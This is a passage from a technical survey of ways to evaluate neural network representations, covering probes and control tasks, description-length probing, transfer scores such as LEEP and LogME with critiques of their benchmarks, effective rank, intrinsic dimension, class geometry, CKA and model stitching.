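*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best model only memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. This gave it the lowest selectivity of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests contradicted that ranking. The paper questions the assumption that features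 contain no information about random tags. Because each tag depends only on the word, features that make the word easy to identify also make the tag easy to learn. Selectivity is therefore safer for comparing probes on one encoder than for comparing encoders.

Researchers still use control tasks, but adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeded more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one of the two models tested and 0.263 for the other.

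### Decodable information and used information

Even a selective probe shows only that information is available. Lee and colleagues separate representation formation, the step from x to φ(x), from representation use, the step from φ(x) to the output. By their definition, a network has formed a linear representation of a property if some linear function W·φ(x) + b predicts the property with an average loss no greater than a chosen tolerance ε. The network uses that representation if editing the property in φ(x) changes the output the way a real change in the property should.

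If the head gives the background a weight of zero, flipping the background in φ(x) leaves every score unchanged, however well a probe can decode it. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) proves this as a general proposition. A readout R may recover a property M from φ(x) even though

P(output | do(M = m₁)) = P(output | do(M = m₂)),

where "do" means setting M by intervention instead of observing it. The gap also appears in trained networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites two studies from 2021, one by Ravichander and colleagues, in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not need, and one by Elazar and colleagues, in which probe accuracy did not track how important a property was to the model's behaviour.

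Whether to measure formation or use depends on what someone plans to do with the network. Formation is the right thing to measure before transfer, because a new head can use information that the old one did not. Finding out whether a deployed classifier relies on a hospital marker requires measuring use. *Use and usability* (2026) makes a similar distinction between potential and actual use in philosophy and neuroscience, and points out that a decodable state may have no effect on the system that contains it.

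### Description length

Probe accuracy also does not measure how many labels or how complex a probe was needed to reach it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort in bits. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the features of n examples, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is the cross-entropy in base 2. But Bob does not have a trained probe, so the code length must also account for learning one.

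In the online code, Alice sends the first t₁ labels at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of classes. Both of them train the same probe on those labels, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their features),

where θᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels. An encoder gets a short code if a probe can predict well after few examples.

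A second version, the variational code, charges for the probe directly:

L = KL(β‖α) − average over weights drawn from β of Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | φ(xᵢ)).

Here α is a distribution over probe weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and β is the distribution after training. Weights that need precise values take more bits to encode.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

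| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbits | 302 kbits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbits | 515 kbits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbits | 717 kbits |

On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the code for the random tags was much longer. This is good evidence that code length can reveal memorisation that accuracy does not. The variational code gave the same ordering, and code lengths were stable across ten probe designs.

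The method doesn't establish which layer represents parts of speech better. The code for the real tags is shorter for layer 1, but Hewitt and Liang's selectivity is higher for layer 2. Code length measures how quickly a probe learns the real task, while selectivity subtracts how well a probe can memorise from how well it does the real task. A layer that makes words easy to identify therefore tends to get a shorter code but lower selectivity.

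### How the ranking depends on the number of labels

Suppose two encoders are used for a new task with two equally common classes. For each number of labels, the table gives invented figures for the loss of a probe trained on that many labels and the online code length for a dataset of that size. Each of the first ten labels takes one bit to encode.

| Labels | Loss, encoder A | Loss, encoder B | Code length, A | Code length, B |
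|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 bits | 0.90 bits | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 55 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 325 | 451 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2,125 | 1,531 |

For example, A's code for 100 labels is 10 + 90 × 0.50 = 55 bits. A has a much lower loss with ten labels, B has a lower loss with 1,000, and the two are equal with all 10,000. A has the shorter code for datasets of 100 or 1,000 labels, but B has the shorter code for the full dataset because it saves more bits on the last 9,000 labels than A saves on the first 1,000.

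Whitney and colleagues describe all these measures with a loss-data curve, which plots validation loss against the number of training labels, n. Probe loss at a fixed n is one point on the curve, and description length is the area under the curve up to that n. They found changes of ranking like the one above on handwritten digits and on part-of-speech tagging with ELMo features. On the digits, an encoder trained without labels to compress and reconstruct images allowed the fastest learning at first but made a very low loss hard to reach.

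Their alternative, surplus description length (SDL), fixes a target loss ε instead of a dataset size:

SDL = Σ over n of max(0, L(n) − ε),

where L(n) is the expected loss after training on n labels. A simpler measure, ε sample complexity, is the smallest n at which L(n) falls to ε. In an ideal version of SDL, ε is the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve, but nobody knows this value for real data.

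With the same blocks as before, a target of 0.35 bits gives A an SDL of 20 and B an SDL of 101, while a target of 0.15 gives 625 for A and 301 for B. The choice of target can therefore reverse the ranking, but more labels will not once both encoders have reached the target and stay there. Choosing a target is an improvement over choosing a number of labels because an engineer is more likely to know what error is acceptable than to have a principled reason for evaluating on 1,000 labels. The choice matters in practice, since most of the difference in reuse between Meng and colleagues' matched encoders disappeared with full supervision.

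A full curve also takes more compute than one probe. Whitney and colleagues' software trains about 100 small networks for each curve, though this took only about two minutes on one GPU.

### LEEP

Engineers who choose from a large collection of networks may want a score that needs no training at all on the target dataset. Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020), in *LEEP*, derive one from the original network's own predictions. LEEP stands for log expected empirical prediction, and its calculation has three steps:

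1. Run the network, with its original head, on each target input xᵢ. This gives a probability θ(xᵢ)_z for every source label z, even if none of those labels fits the image.
2. Count how often each source label goes with each target label y:

 P(y, z) = (1/n) × sum of θ(xᵢ)_z over the examples with label y.

 Dividing by P(z), the total over all y, gives P(y | z).
3. Predict target labels by way of the source labels, and average the log-probability of the correct ones:

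 LEEP = (1/n) Σᵢ log [Σ_z P(yᵢ | z) × θ(xᵢ)_z].

Suppose a network whose only labels are "cat" and "dog" classifies equal numbers of lions and wolves. It assigns each lion a 90% probability of "cat" and each wolf a 90% probability of "dog". Then P(lion | cat) = 0.9 and P(lion | dog) = 0.1, so for a lion, the predictor assigns the correct label a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. LEEP is log 0.82 = −0.20, and a perfect score would be 0.

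Now suppose the task is to tell spaniels from setters, and the network gives every photograph a 90% probability of "dog". The source labels no longer help, and LEEP is log 0.5 = −0.69, the score for guessing. The encoder may still separate the breeds perfectly in φ(x), because LEEP uses only the old head's outputs. Nguyen and colleagues prove that LEEP can't exceed the average log-likelihood of the best new head on the frozen encoder, provided that the heads considered include LEEP's own predictor. In this example, the best new head could score far higher than LEEP.

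To test LEEP, Nguyen and colleagues used 200 random subsets of CIFAR-100's classes as target tasks, each with 2 to 100 classes. They report that LEEP predicted transfer accuracy better than earlier scores did. But tasks with more classes are usually harder, and LEEP also tends to be lower on them. Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022), in *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*, built a similar test on four datasets and added a baseline that only counts the classes. They measured agreement with a weighted Kendall's τ, which is 1 when a score puts the tasks in the right order and −1 when it reverses them, and which gives more weight to the top of the ranking. LEEP averaged 0.876 and the class count 0.866. When every task had the same number of classes, LEEP's average fell to 0.424. Much of LEEP's apparent success in this kind of test therefore comes from differences in the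 number of classes, which can be counted without an encoder.

### LogME

You, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *LogME*, score the features directly, so their method also works for encoders that have no source labels. LogME is the logarithm of the maximum evidence. It assumes that a linear head with weights w produces the labels, plus some noise, and computes

LogME = max over α and β of (1/n) log ∫ p(y | φ, w, β) × p(w | α) dw,

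where α controls how large the weights are likely to be and β how noisy the labels are. For several classes, the calculation treats each class as its own yes-or-no target and averages the results.

The integral in LogME averages the fit over all possible weights, whereas an ordinary probe is scored on its single best set. An encoder therefore scores well if a broad range of modest weights fits the labels, and poorly if only one finely tuned set does. The LogME paper describes maximum evidence as immune to overfitting. Averaging does avoid selecting an over-specialised head, but a score computed from a few images still depends on which images are used. Like a linear probe, LogME measures the features before fine-tuning, which may change them.

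### Whether the rankings hold up

Agostinelli and colleagues also varied the candidate networks, the target dataset and the statistic used to judge the scores, which gave 715,000 combinations. When the goal was to choose a source dataset for semantic segmentation (labelling every pixel of an image), LogME was the best of five scores in 56% of cases, and N-LEEP, a version of LEEP that replaces the source labels with clusters of features, was best in 4%. When the goal was to choose an architecture for image classification, N-LEEP was best in 73% of cases and LogME in 17%.

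They then measured how similarly the five scores ranked in two experiments that differed in only one component, with 1 meaning the same order every time. When that component was the target dataset, agreement averaged 0.23 for segmentation and 0.62 for classification. The 715,000 combinations are far from independent, because they reuse 17 trained networks in one setting and 19 in the other, but they are enough to show that a score's success on a few datasets is weak evidence that it will succeed on the next one.

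Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, found a more basic problem in the standard benchmark for such scores, which has 11 ImageNet networks. They ranked the networks in one fixed order, based mainly on size, and used it for every dataset. This ranking's weighted τ averaged 0.91, compared with 0.57 for LogME, the best of the scores. When they removed the larger versions of the same architectures, the weighted τ of every score fell below 0.6 on all but two datasets.

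The fixed order relies on knowledge of which architectures usually perform best, so it is not a fair comparison on an unfamiliar set of networks. But it does show that the benchmark barely tests whether a score responds to the target dataset. It is also consistent with the finding that ImageNet accuracy predicts transfer well across a wide range of networks. Transfer scores did worst at choosing between networks of similar accuracy, where they would be most useful.

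Results on medical images are mixed. *Analysis of Transferability Estimation Metrics for Surgical Phase Recognition* (2025) reports a Kendall's τ of about 0.83 for LogME on two sets of surgical videos, while another score, TransRate, tended to rank the better networks lower. In *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026) found that seven scores agreed poorly with fine-tuning results on all eight of their datasets. They also repeated the scoring on random subsets. In five samples of about 27 images each, 5% of a breast ultrasound dataset, LogME ranked an encoder trained on blood cells first four times and last once.

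The scores only partly explain the low agreement, because the ranking they are supposed to predict is also unstable. On the same ultrasound dataset, an encoder trained on colon tissue tied for second of 12 by accuracy but came eleventh by AUC. The test set has only 156 images, and the most accurate encoder classified four more of them correctly than those tied for second. Claßen and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the medical domain, but they tested only one architecture and no natural images as targets. Singh and colleagues' results suggest that candidates with similar performance would be hard to rank in any domain.

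### Disentanglement scores

Researchers sometimes score an encoder by whether each feature corresponds to one factor of the data, such as colour or size. The DCI score, which Eastwood and Williams proposed in 2018, has three parts: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. It requires data with known factors. A probe learns to predict each factor j from the features, and R_ij records how important feature i was, for instance the absolute size of its weight. With K factors, the disentanglement of feature i is

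Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ, where Pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ.

A feature's disentanglement score is 1 if the feature matters for only one factor, and 0 if it matters equally for all. The overall score weights each feature by its total importance. Completeness applies the same formula with features and factors swapped, to measure whether each factor depends on one feature. Informativeness is the probe's prediction error.

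If φ(x) = (shape, colour), both features have a disentanglement of 1. A feature with importances of 0.9 and 0.1 for the two factors scores 0.53. Rotating the original features by 45 degrees makes each depend equally on shape and colour, so disentanglement drops to 0, although a linear probe predicts both factors as well as before. DCI disentanglement therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, which matters for inspecting or editing single features but not for fitting an unpenalised linear head. Even an encoder that met all the conditions of Reizinger and colleagues' theorem could score poorly, since the theorem guarantees recovery of the true factors only up to a linear map.

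Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that learning disentangled features from unlabelled data is impossible without assumptions about the model or the data. Suppose two independent factors, each with a standard normal distribution, generate the images. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two new independent normal factors that mix the old ones, and an adjusted generator can produce exactly the same images from them, so no number of images is enough to determine which pair is the real one. The theorem extends this to other distributions of independent factors. Labels or restrictions on the generator can make it possible to identify the real pair.

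They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. The random seed and training settings often mattered more than the method, and they found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels. They also found no clear evidence that more disentangled features let a later predictor learn from fewer labels, though the prediction tasks they used mostly consisted of recovering the factors themselves. In the same year, van Steenkiste and colleagues found that disentangled features did speed up learning on visual puzzles that require abstract reasoning. The benefit seems to depend on the task, so a DCI score cannot replace a test on the task itself.

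### Testing on many groups and tasks

The direct alternative is to fit a head or fine-tune on several real tasks, and report accuracy for each task and each known group. If a_t is the accuracy on task t of T, the usual summaries are

average = (1/T) Σ a_t and worst case = min over t of a_t.

An encoder that scores 90%, 90% and 60% on three tasks has a slightly higher average than one that scores 80%, 80% and 79%, but its lowest score is much lower. The lowest score can also mislead, because it may only reflect how hard that task is. Comparing each score with the best that any encoder achieved on the same task helps correct for this.

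Two collections made this kind of evaluation common. Zhai and colleagues introduced the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark in 2019. It has 19 tasks, including counting objects and judging distances, and allows 1,000 labelled examples for each. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released WILDS in 2021. It has ten datasets with natural shifts, such as new hospitals and new cameras, and for several of them it reports performance on the worst group or region.

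Fine-tuning every candidate takes much more computation than calculating a transfer score. Claßen and colleagues fine-tuned 12 networks on each of eight datasets and tried 50 combinations of settings for each pair. By their figures, fine-tuning on the full datasets used about 139 kilowatt-hours when they tuned for AUC, nearly half of it on the largest dataset. This approach is practical for choosing among 12 small networks, but not among hundreds of large ones.

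Labels can cost more than computing. If a rare group has 25 test images and the true accuracy is 80%, the 95% margin of error is about 16 percentage points. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 1,500 labeled images of that group. The lowest accuracy measured across many small groups also tends to be below the true minimum, because some groups score low by chance.

Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 address different weaknesses. Singh and colleagues recommend comparing networks of similar size, with one from each architectural family, so that a benchmark does not reward picking the largest. Claßen and colleagues repeat the scoring on five random subsets of each size and compare the rankings using three correlation statistics. In *Benchmarking Transferability*, Kazemi, Rezvani and Baktashmotlagh (2025) test transfer scores under one protocol across varied settings and again find that their performance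 depends on the setting. Paired tests like those in SpurAudio and in Müller and Berens' X-ray study are more informative about shortcuts than additional ordinary datasets would be, because only the spurious association changes within each pair.

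## Measures of feature geometry and similarity

Measures of feature geometry and similarity need no labels for a new task, though some use the labels of the original task. Researchers can run the new task's images through an encoder and study the cloud of points that the vectors φ(x) form. Geometric measures describe one encoder's cloud, for example by how many directions it spreads in. Similarity measures compare the clouds that two encoders produce from the same images.

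### Effective rank, participation ratio and spectral slope

The feature vectors of n images form the rows of a matrix X. Its singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, measure how far the vectors spread along a set of perpendicular directions. If an encoder has 2,048 features but all its vectors lie in a ten-dimensional subspace, a linear head can use only ten dimensions.

Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, measure this spread by effective rank. They divide each singular value by the total to get pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσ, then take the exponential of the entropy:

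RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

Four values of 0.25 give 4. Values of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.18, although a strict count of directions would still be four.

The participation ratio uses the eigenvalues λᵢ of the features' covariance matrix, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values if each feature has a mean of zero:

participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

Squaring makes weak directions count for even less.

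| Normalised singular values | RankMe | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 2.56 | 1.12 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.18 | 1.00 |

A third measure, α-ReQ, describes how quickly the eigenvalues shrink. It assumes that λᵢ is proportional to i^−α and estimates α by fitting a straight line to the eigenvalues on a log-log plot. The tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first if α is 1 and a hundredth if α is 2. *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022) reported that networks with α close to 1 tended to do well on later tasks.

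Effective rank is used as a measure of quality because a theorem published by Cover in 1965 implies that points in more dimensions are easier to separate with a linear boundary. Garrido and colleagues tested RankMe on 110 ResNet-50s, which they trained on ImageNet without labels using five methods. Within a method, networks with a higher effective rank generally had more accurate linear probes, both on ImageNet and on other datasets. But on Stanford Cars, the best network from one method did not have the highest rank. They therefore call a high rank necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and advise using it only to compare runs of the same method.

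The earlier example of eight objects that differ in shape, colour and size shows why rank is not sufficient. It also shows that a low effective rank can be harmless if the new head can rescale the features.

| What the encoder outputs | RankMe | Best accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 1.00 | 50% |
| Shape, colour and size | 3.00 | 100% |
| Shape multiplied by 98, colour and size | 1.12 | 100% |
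| Shape and two random numbers, each +1 or −1 | about 3 | 50% |

### Intrinsic dimension

Effective rank measures how many flat dimensions a cloud of points fills. Intrinsic dimension also allows for curved surfaces. Points around a circle have an effective rank of 2 but an intrinsic dimension of 1, because the angle alone locates each point.

In 2019, Ansuini and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of a layer from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours, r₁ and r₂:

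intrinsic dimension = n / Σ log(r₂/r₁).

In many dimensions, a point's nearest neighbours are almost equally far away. If the second neighbour is typically about 10% farther than the first, the logarithm of the ratio of their distances is about 0.1, and the estimated intrinsic dimension is the reciprocal, about 10. Ansuini and colleagues found that networks with a lower intrinsic dimension in the last hidden layer had higher test accuracy.

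The estimated dimension depends on the scale of the features. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) points out that stretching one coordinate far enough makes a finite sample appear one-dimensional, whatever its true dimension.

### The tunnel effect

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, examined how rank changes from layer to layer. They trained networks on small photographs, then fitted a linear probe to every layer and measured each layer's numerical rank, the number of singular values of its covariance matrix that exceed a thousandth of the largest.

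In VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, a probe on the seventh layer reached 98% of the network's final accuracy on CIFAR-10. Masarczyk and colleagues call the layers up to this point the extractor and the rest the tunnel. Across the tunnel's layers, the representations of each class contracted towards their centre, the class centres moved apart, and the numerical rank of the representations fell to about ten, the number of classes. Adding layers to a fully connected network lengthened the tunnel but not the extractor.

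They then fitted probes for ten classes from CIFAR-100 to the same frozen layers. In most experiments, accuracy was highest at the last layer before the tunnel and fell along with the rank in later layers. An engineer who reuses φ(x) may therefore be choosing the wrong layer.

The size of this effect depends on the original task. Networks trained on more classes had shorter tunnels, and their accuracy on new tasks began to fall at a later layer. A ResNet-34 needed 20 of its 34 layers to reach 95% of its final accuracy on CIFAR-10, but 29 on CIFAR-100. The effect could be smaller still for a network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

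Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers reset the tunnel layers to their initial weights, so these layers are not redundant. The experiments do not prove that the falling rank causes the worse transfer, since both occur in the same layers. But this explanation is consistent with the earlier evidence on class separation.

### The geometry of classes

Chou and colleagues looked for measurements on the original dataset that predict how well a network's features transfer. They treat each class as a cloud that includes every point between its members. They then project the clouds onto a random subspace and check whether a linear boundary can still separate the classes. The critical dimension, N_crit, is the smallest number of dimensions at which the classes remain separable in at least half of the projections. A low value means that the classes are far enough apart to be separated using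 only a few random dimensions.

Their theory expresses the critical dimension in terms of three properties of the clouds:

N_crit = P × D / [Ψ × (1 + 1/R²)],

where

- P is the number of classes;
- D, the effective dimension, is roughly the number of directions in which members of a class vary;
- R, the effective radius, is the spread of a class relative to the length of its average feature vector;
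- Ψ, the effective utility, runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the network shrinks the variation within classes without making them correspondingly easier to separate.

All three give more weight to the points that matter most for drawing a boundary. For two classes with D = 10, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, the critical dimension is about 11. Halving D alone reduces it to 5.6, and halving R alone reduces it to 4.4. A low effective dimension therefore makes the original classes easier to separate.

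For new classes, the relationship was reversed. The study's CIFAR-10 networks came from five architecture families, and all had a training accuracy above 99%. Their test accuracy, which was between 88% and 95%, poorly predicted their accuracy on CIFAR-100's classes. Networks with a higher effective dimension, utility or participation ratio within the CIFAR-10 classes usually did better on the new classes. The result also held on ImageNet classes, and when the researchers measured the geometry on training images instead of test images. Numerical rank also predicted transfer in all but a few settings.

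Ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor when the classes stayed the same and only the image quality changed. It did not always work, however, for the CIFAR-10 images with added noise, altered brightness or pixelation. The result fits the linear relationship that Miller and colleagues found between accuracy on ordinary test data and accuracy on similarly shifted data.

### Choosing between two sets of ImageNet weights

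The second part of the study tested these measures on PyTorch's older and newer ImageNet weights for 20 architectures. Chou and colleagues predicted that the set with higher effective dimension and higher utility would transfer better. They made no prediction when the two measures disagreed or the differences were within the margin of error. They then fitted linear probes for nine new datasets, including flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions.

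The predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), while choosing the set with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time. The paper states that the measures produced predictions for 15 architectures, which would make 135 comparisons on nine datasets, but its detailed results list only 14. The 37% appears to cover all 20 architectures, since 67 out of 180 matches the reported 37.22%. Across the 126 comparisons in the detailed results, choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right 40 times (32%).

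The much simpler rule of always choosing the older weights would have done nearly as well, getting 85 of the 126 comparisons right (67%). The geometric measures beat this rule only on Wide ResNet-50, the one listed architecture for which they favoured the newer weights. There was some reason to expect the rule to work, though not to be sure of it, because newer training recipes often include label smoothing, which Kornblith and colleagues had already found to make frozen features less useful for other tasks. The 14 architectures are therefore closer to repeated tests of one change in training practice than to 14 independent tests.

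Two of the three vision transformers also went against the prediction. For the largest, ViT-H/14, the measures were right on one of nine datasets. For ViT-L/16, they were right on four, although its two sets of weights had the biggest difference in effective dimension of any pair (9.56 and 6.49). Unlike the other pairs, each transformer's pair has one set of weights from fitting a linear head to a frozen pretrained encoder and another from fine-tuning the whole network on ImageNet.

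Other measures, including the participation ratio and NC1 (the measure of neural collapse), were right between 62% and 76% of the time, alone or in pairs, and some did slightly better than effective dimension and utility together. The study is good evidence that variation within classes contains information about transfer that accuracy does not. It gives little reason to prefer the more elaborate theory to the participation ratio, which can be computed in one line of code.

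### Why both low and high dimension can be good

Ansuini and colleagues associated good features with low dimension, while Chou and colleagues associated them with high dimension. The two findings concern different tasks. Removing variation within classes makes the original classes easier to separate, but a new task may depend on that variation.

Among the eight objects, for example, the circles vary along no dimensions under the shape-only encoder and along two under the full encoder, which can also support a head for colour.

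More dimensions are not always better. Adding ten random numbers of the same size to the full encoder would raise the participation ratio of the circles from 2 to 12 and make every later task harder to learn. An untrained network also has a high effective dimension, because it has not yet learned to ignore irrelevant variation, but its features are poor. Chou and colleagues therefore limit their claim to networks that have learned the original task about equally well. Among these, a low dimension suggests that training has removed too much. When trained networks are compared with untrained ones, a low dimension mostly shows that training has worked.

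The two studies also measure different clouds. Ansuini and colleagues put all the classes together, while Chou and colleagues measure each class separately.

### A comparison of 260 networks

Arputharaj and colleagues compared seven label-free measures on the same networks and datasets. For each of 260 vision models, they computed the measures on the model's features for images from a new task, then fitted a linear classifier to those features. The table shows each measure's rank correlation with the classifier's accuracy. Brackets mark results that were not statistically significant. If lower intrinsic dimension is better, its correlation should be negative.

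| Dataset | Intrinsic dimension, all models | Intrinsic dimension, supervised | Intrinsic dimension, ResNets | RankMe, all models | RankMe, supervised | RankMe, ResNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | −0.60 | −0.56 | (−0.06) | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet | −0.63 | −0.59 | −0.45 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Food-101 | −0.37 | (−0.23) | (0.28) | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Flowers-102 | −0.76 | −0.66 | −0.62 | (0.09) | (0.18) | 0.65 |
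| Places-365 (scenes) | −0.18 | (−0.11) | (0.17) | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | −0.21 | (−0.19) | (−0.09) | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

The paper concludes that intrinsic dimension is the most reliable of the seven measures. Across all the models, it was the only one with a significant correlation in the same direction on every dataset. It did less well among supervised networks, where it was significant on three datasets and RankMe on five. When the researchers analysed four families of architectures separately, RankMe was significant in 23 of the 24 combinations of family and dataset, and intrinsic dimension in 16.

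But RankMe's success may largely reflect network size. An encoder with more features can have a higher effective rank, and the larger networks in a family are usually also more accurate. When the researchers divided RankMe by the number of features, only one of the 24 correlations was significantly positive, and eight were significantly negative. Intrinsic dimension did better on a similar check, remaining significant on five of the six datasets after they controlled for the number of parameters.

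The other measures were useful only in some settings or not at all. Self-Cluster measures how closely feature vectors bunch together in direction. For networks trained without labels, its correlations were between −0.63 and −0.91 on five datasets, but for supervised networks they were not significant on any dataset. The results also went against the claim that a spectral slope near 1 is best. Among networks with slopes below 1, those closer to 1 did significantly worse on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and Places-365.

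Low intrinsic dimension went with good transfer here, which seems to contradict Chou and colleagues. However, Arputharaj and colleagues measured the dimension of all the new task's images together, not the variation within the old classes. A low dimension across the new images may mean the features vary mostly with the differences between the new classes. That would also explain why the measure worked better on objects than on scenes or satellite images, which have less in common with most networks' training data.

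### Tracking a known decline

Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, tested whether a measure would detect damage during training, which a comparison of finished networks does not show. Kakati trained small encoders without labels, using LeJEPA, on computer-generated images made from three known factors. Throughout training, Kakati measured how accurately a linear readout could recover the factors from the frozen features, as an average R² that the paper calls readability.

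In nine of ten runs with the default settings, readability rose, then dropped abruptly and never returned to its peak. Over the same period, the training loss kept falling and RankMe rose. Kakati also compared runs in which readability declined with runs at the same settings in which it did not. Eight of 11 label-free signals, including RankMe, had better values in the declining runs at every checkpoint after the drop began.

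Choosing the checkpoint with the highest RankMe gave readability a median of 0.21 below that of the best available checkpoint, the same shortfall as taking the last one. Standard methods for detecting sudden changes did little better. Even the best combination of signal and method, chosen in hindsight, detected only 9 of 26 declines within ten epochs.

The explanation is the same as for the encoder with random numbers among the eight objects. Effective rank depends on how evenly the features spread over directions, so it can rise while the features lose the information someone wants. The experiment used one image generator and small encoders, and a different training method on the same images produced no decline. It therefore shows that these signals can fail badly, but not how often.

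### Centred kernel alignment

Researchers also compare encoders with each other. The most common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y hold two encoders' features for the same images, after subtracting the mean of each feature. The linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Another way to compute it starts from the dot product between the features of every pair of images, which gives one table of similarities per encoder. As *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, and runs from 0 to 1.

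Rotating the features or multiplying them all by the same number does not change CKA. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) notes that other invertible linear maps can change CKA but not measures based on canonical correlation. This difference matters for judging usefulness. In the example of the eight objects, the "stretched" encoder outputs all three properties but multiplies shape by 10.

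| Encoders compared | CKA |
|---|---|
| Full encoder and shape-only encoder | 0.58 |
| Full encoder and stretched encoder | 0.59 |
| Shape-only encoder and stretched encoder | 0.9999 |

By this measure, the stretched encoder is almost identical to the shape-only encoder, although a linear head can recover colour perfectly from the stretched encoder's features and not at all from the shape-only encoder's. Linear regression would reveal the difference, because the stretched encoder's features predict the full encoder's features perfectly, while the shape-only encoder's features explain only a third of the variance in them.

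Similarly, Masarczyk and colleagues found that the tunnel layers of a trained fully connected network were very similar under CKA, even though the tunnel made features worse for new classes. CKA is better suited to finding corresponding layers. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) used it partly because Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues showed in 2019 that it matches layers well between networks with different random starting weights.

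### Model stitching

Stitching tests whether one network can work with another's features. Researchers join the early layers of network A to the later layers of network B with a simple trainable layer, S:

stitched network(x) = B_late(S(A_early(x))).

Model stitching connects the early layers of one network, A, to the later layers of another, B, through a small added layer, S. Researchers freeze both networks, train only S on the original task, and compare the stitched network's accuracy with B's. Lenc and Vedaldi used this test in their work on equivariance. In 2021, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak found that they could stitch together good networks of the same architecture with almost no loss of accuracy, even when one had learned from labels and the other without them.

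If S is linear, stitching ignores any difference that a linear map can correct, including the stretched feature that lowered CKA. It also ignores any information that B's later layers do not need. A shape-only encoder would stitch perfectly to a head that classifies shape, even if that head came from an encoder that also recorded colour and size. Stitching in the opposite direction would work just as well, so the test would not show that one encoder had lost two properties.

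CKA and model stitching measure how similar two encoders are, not how good they are. Two networks that both detect pasture instead of cows can have a CKA close to 1 and be stitched together without losing accuracy. If researchers used one of these networks as the reference, an encoder that recognises cows would probably get a lower CKA score than another pasture detector.
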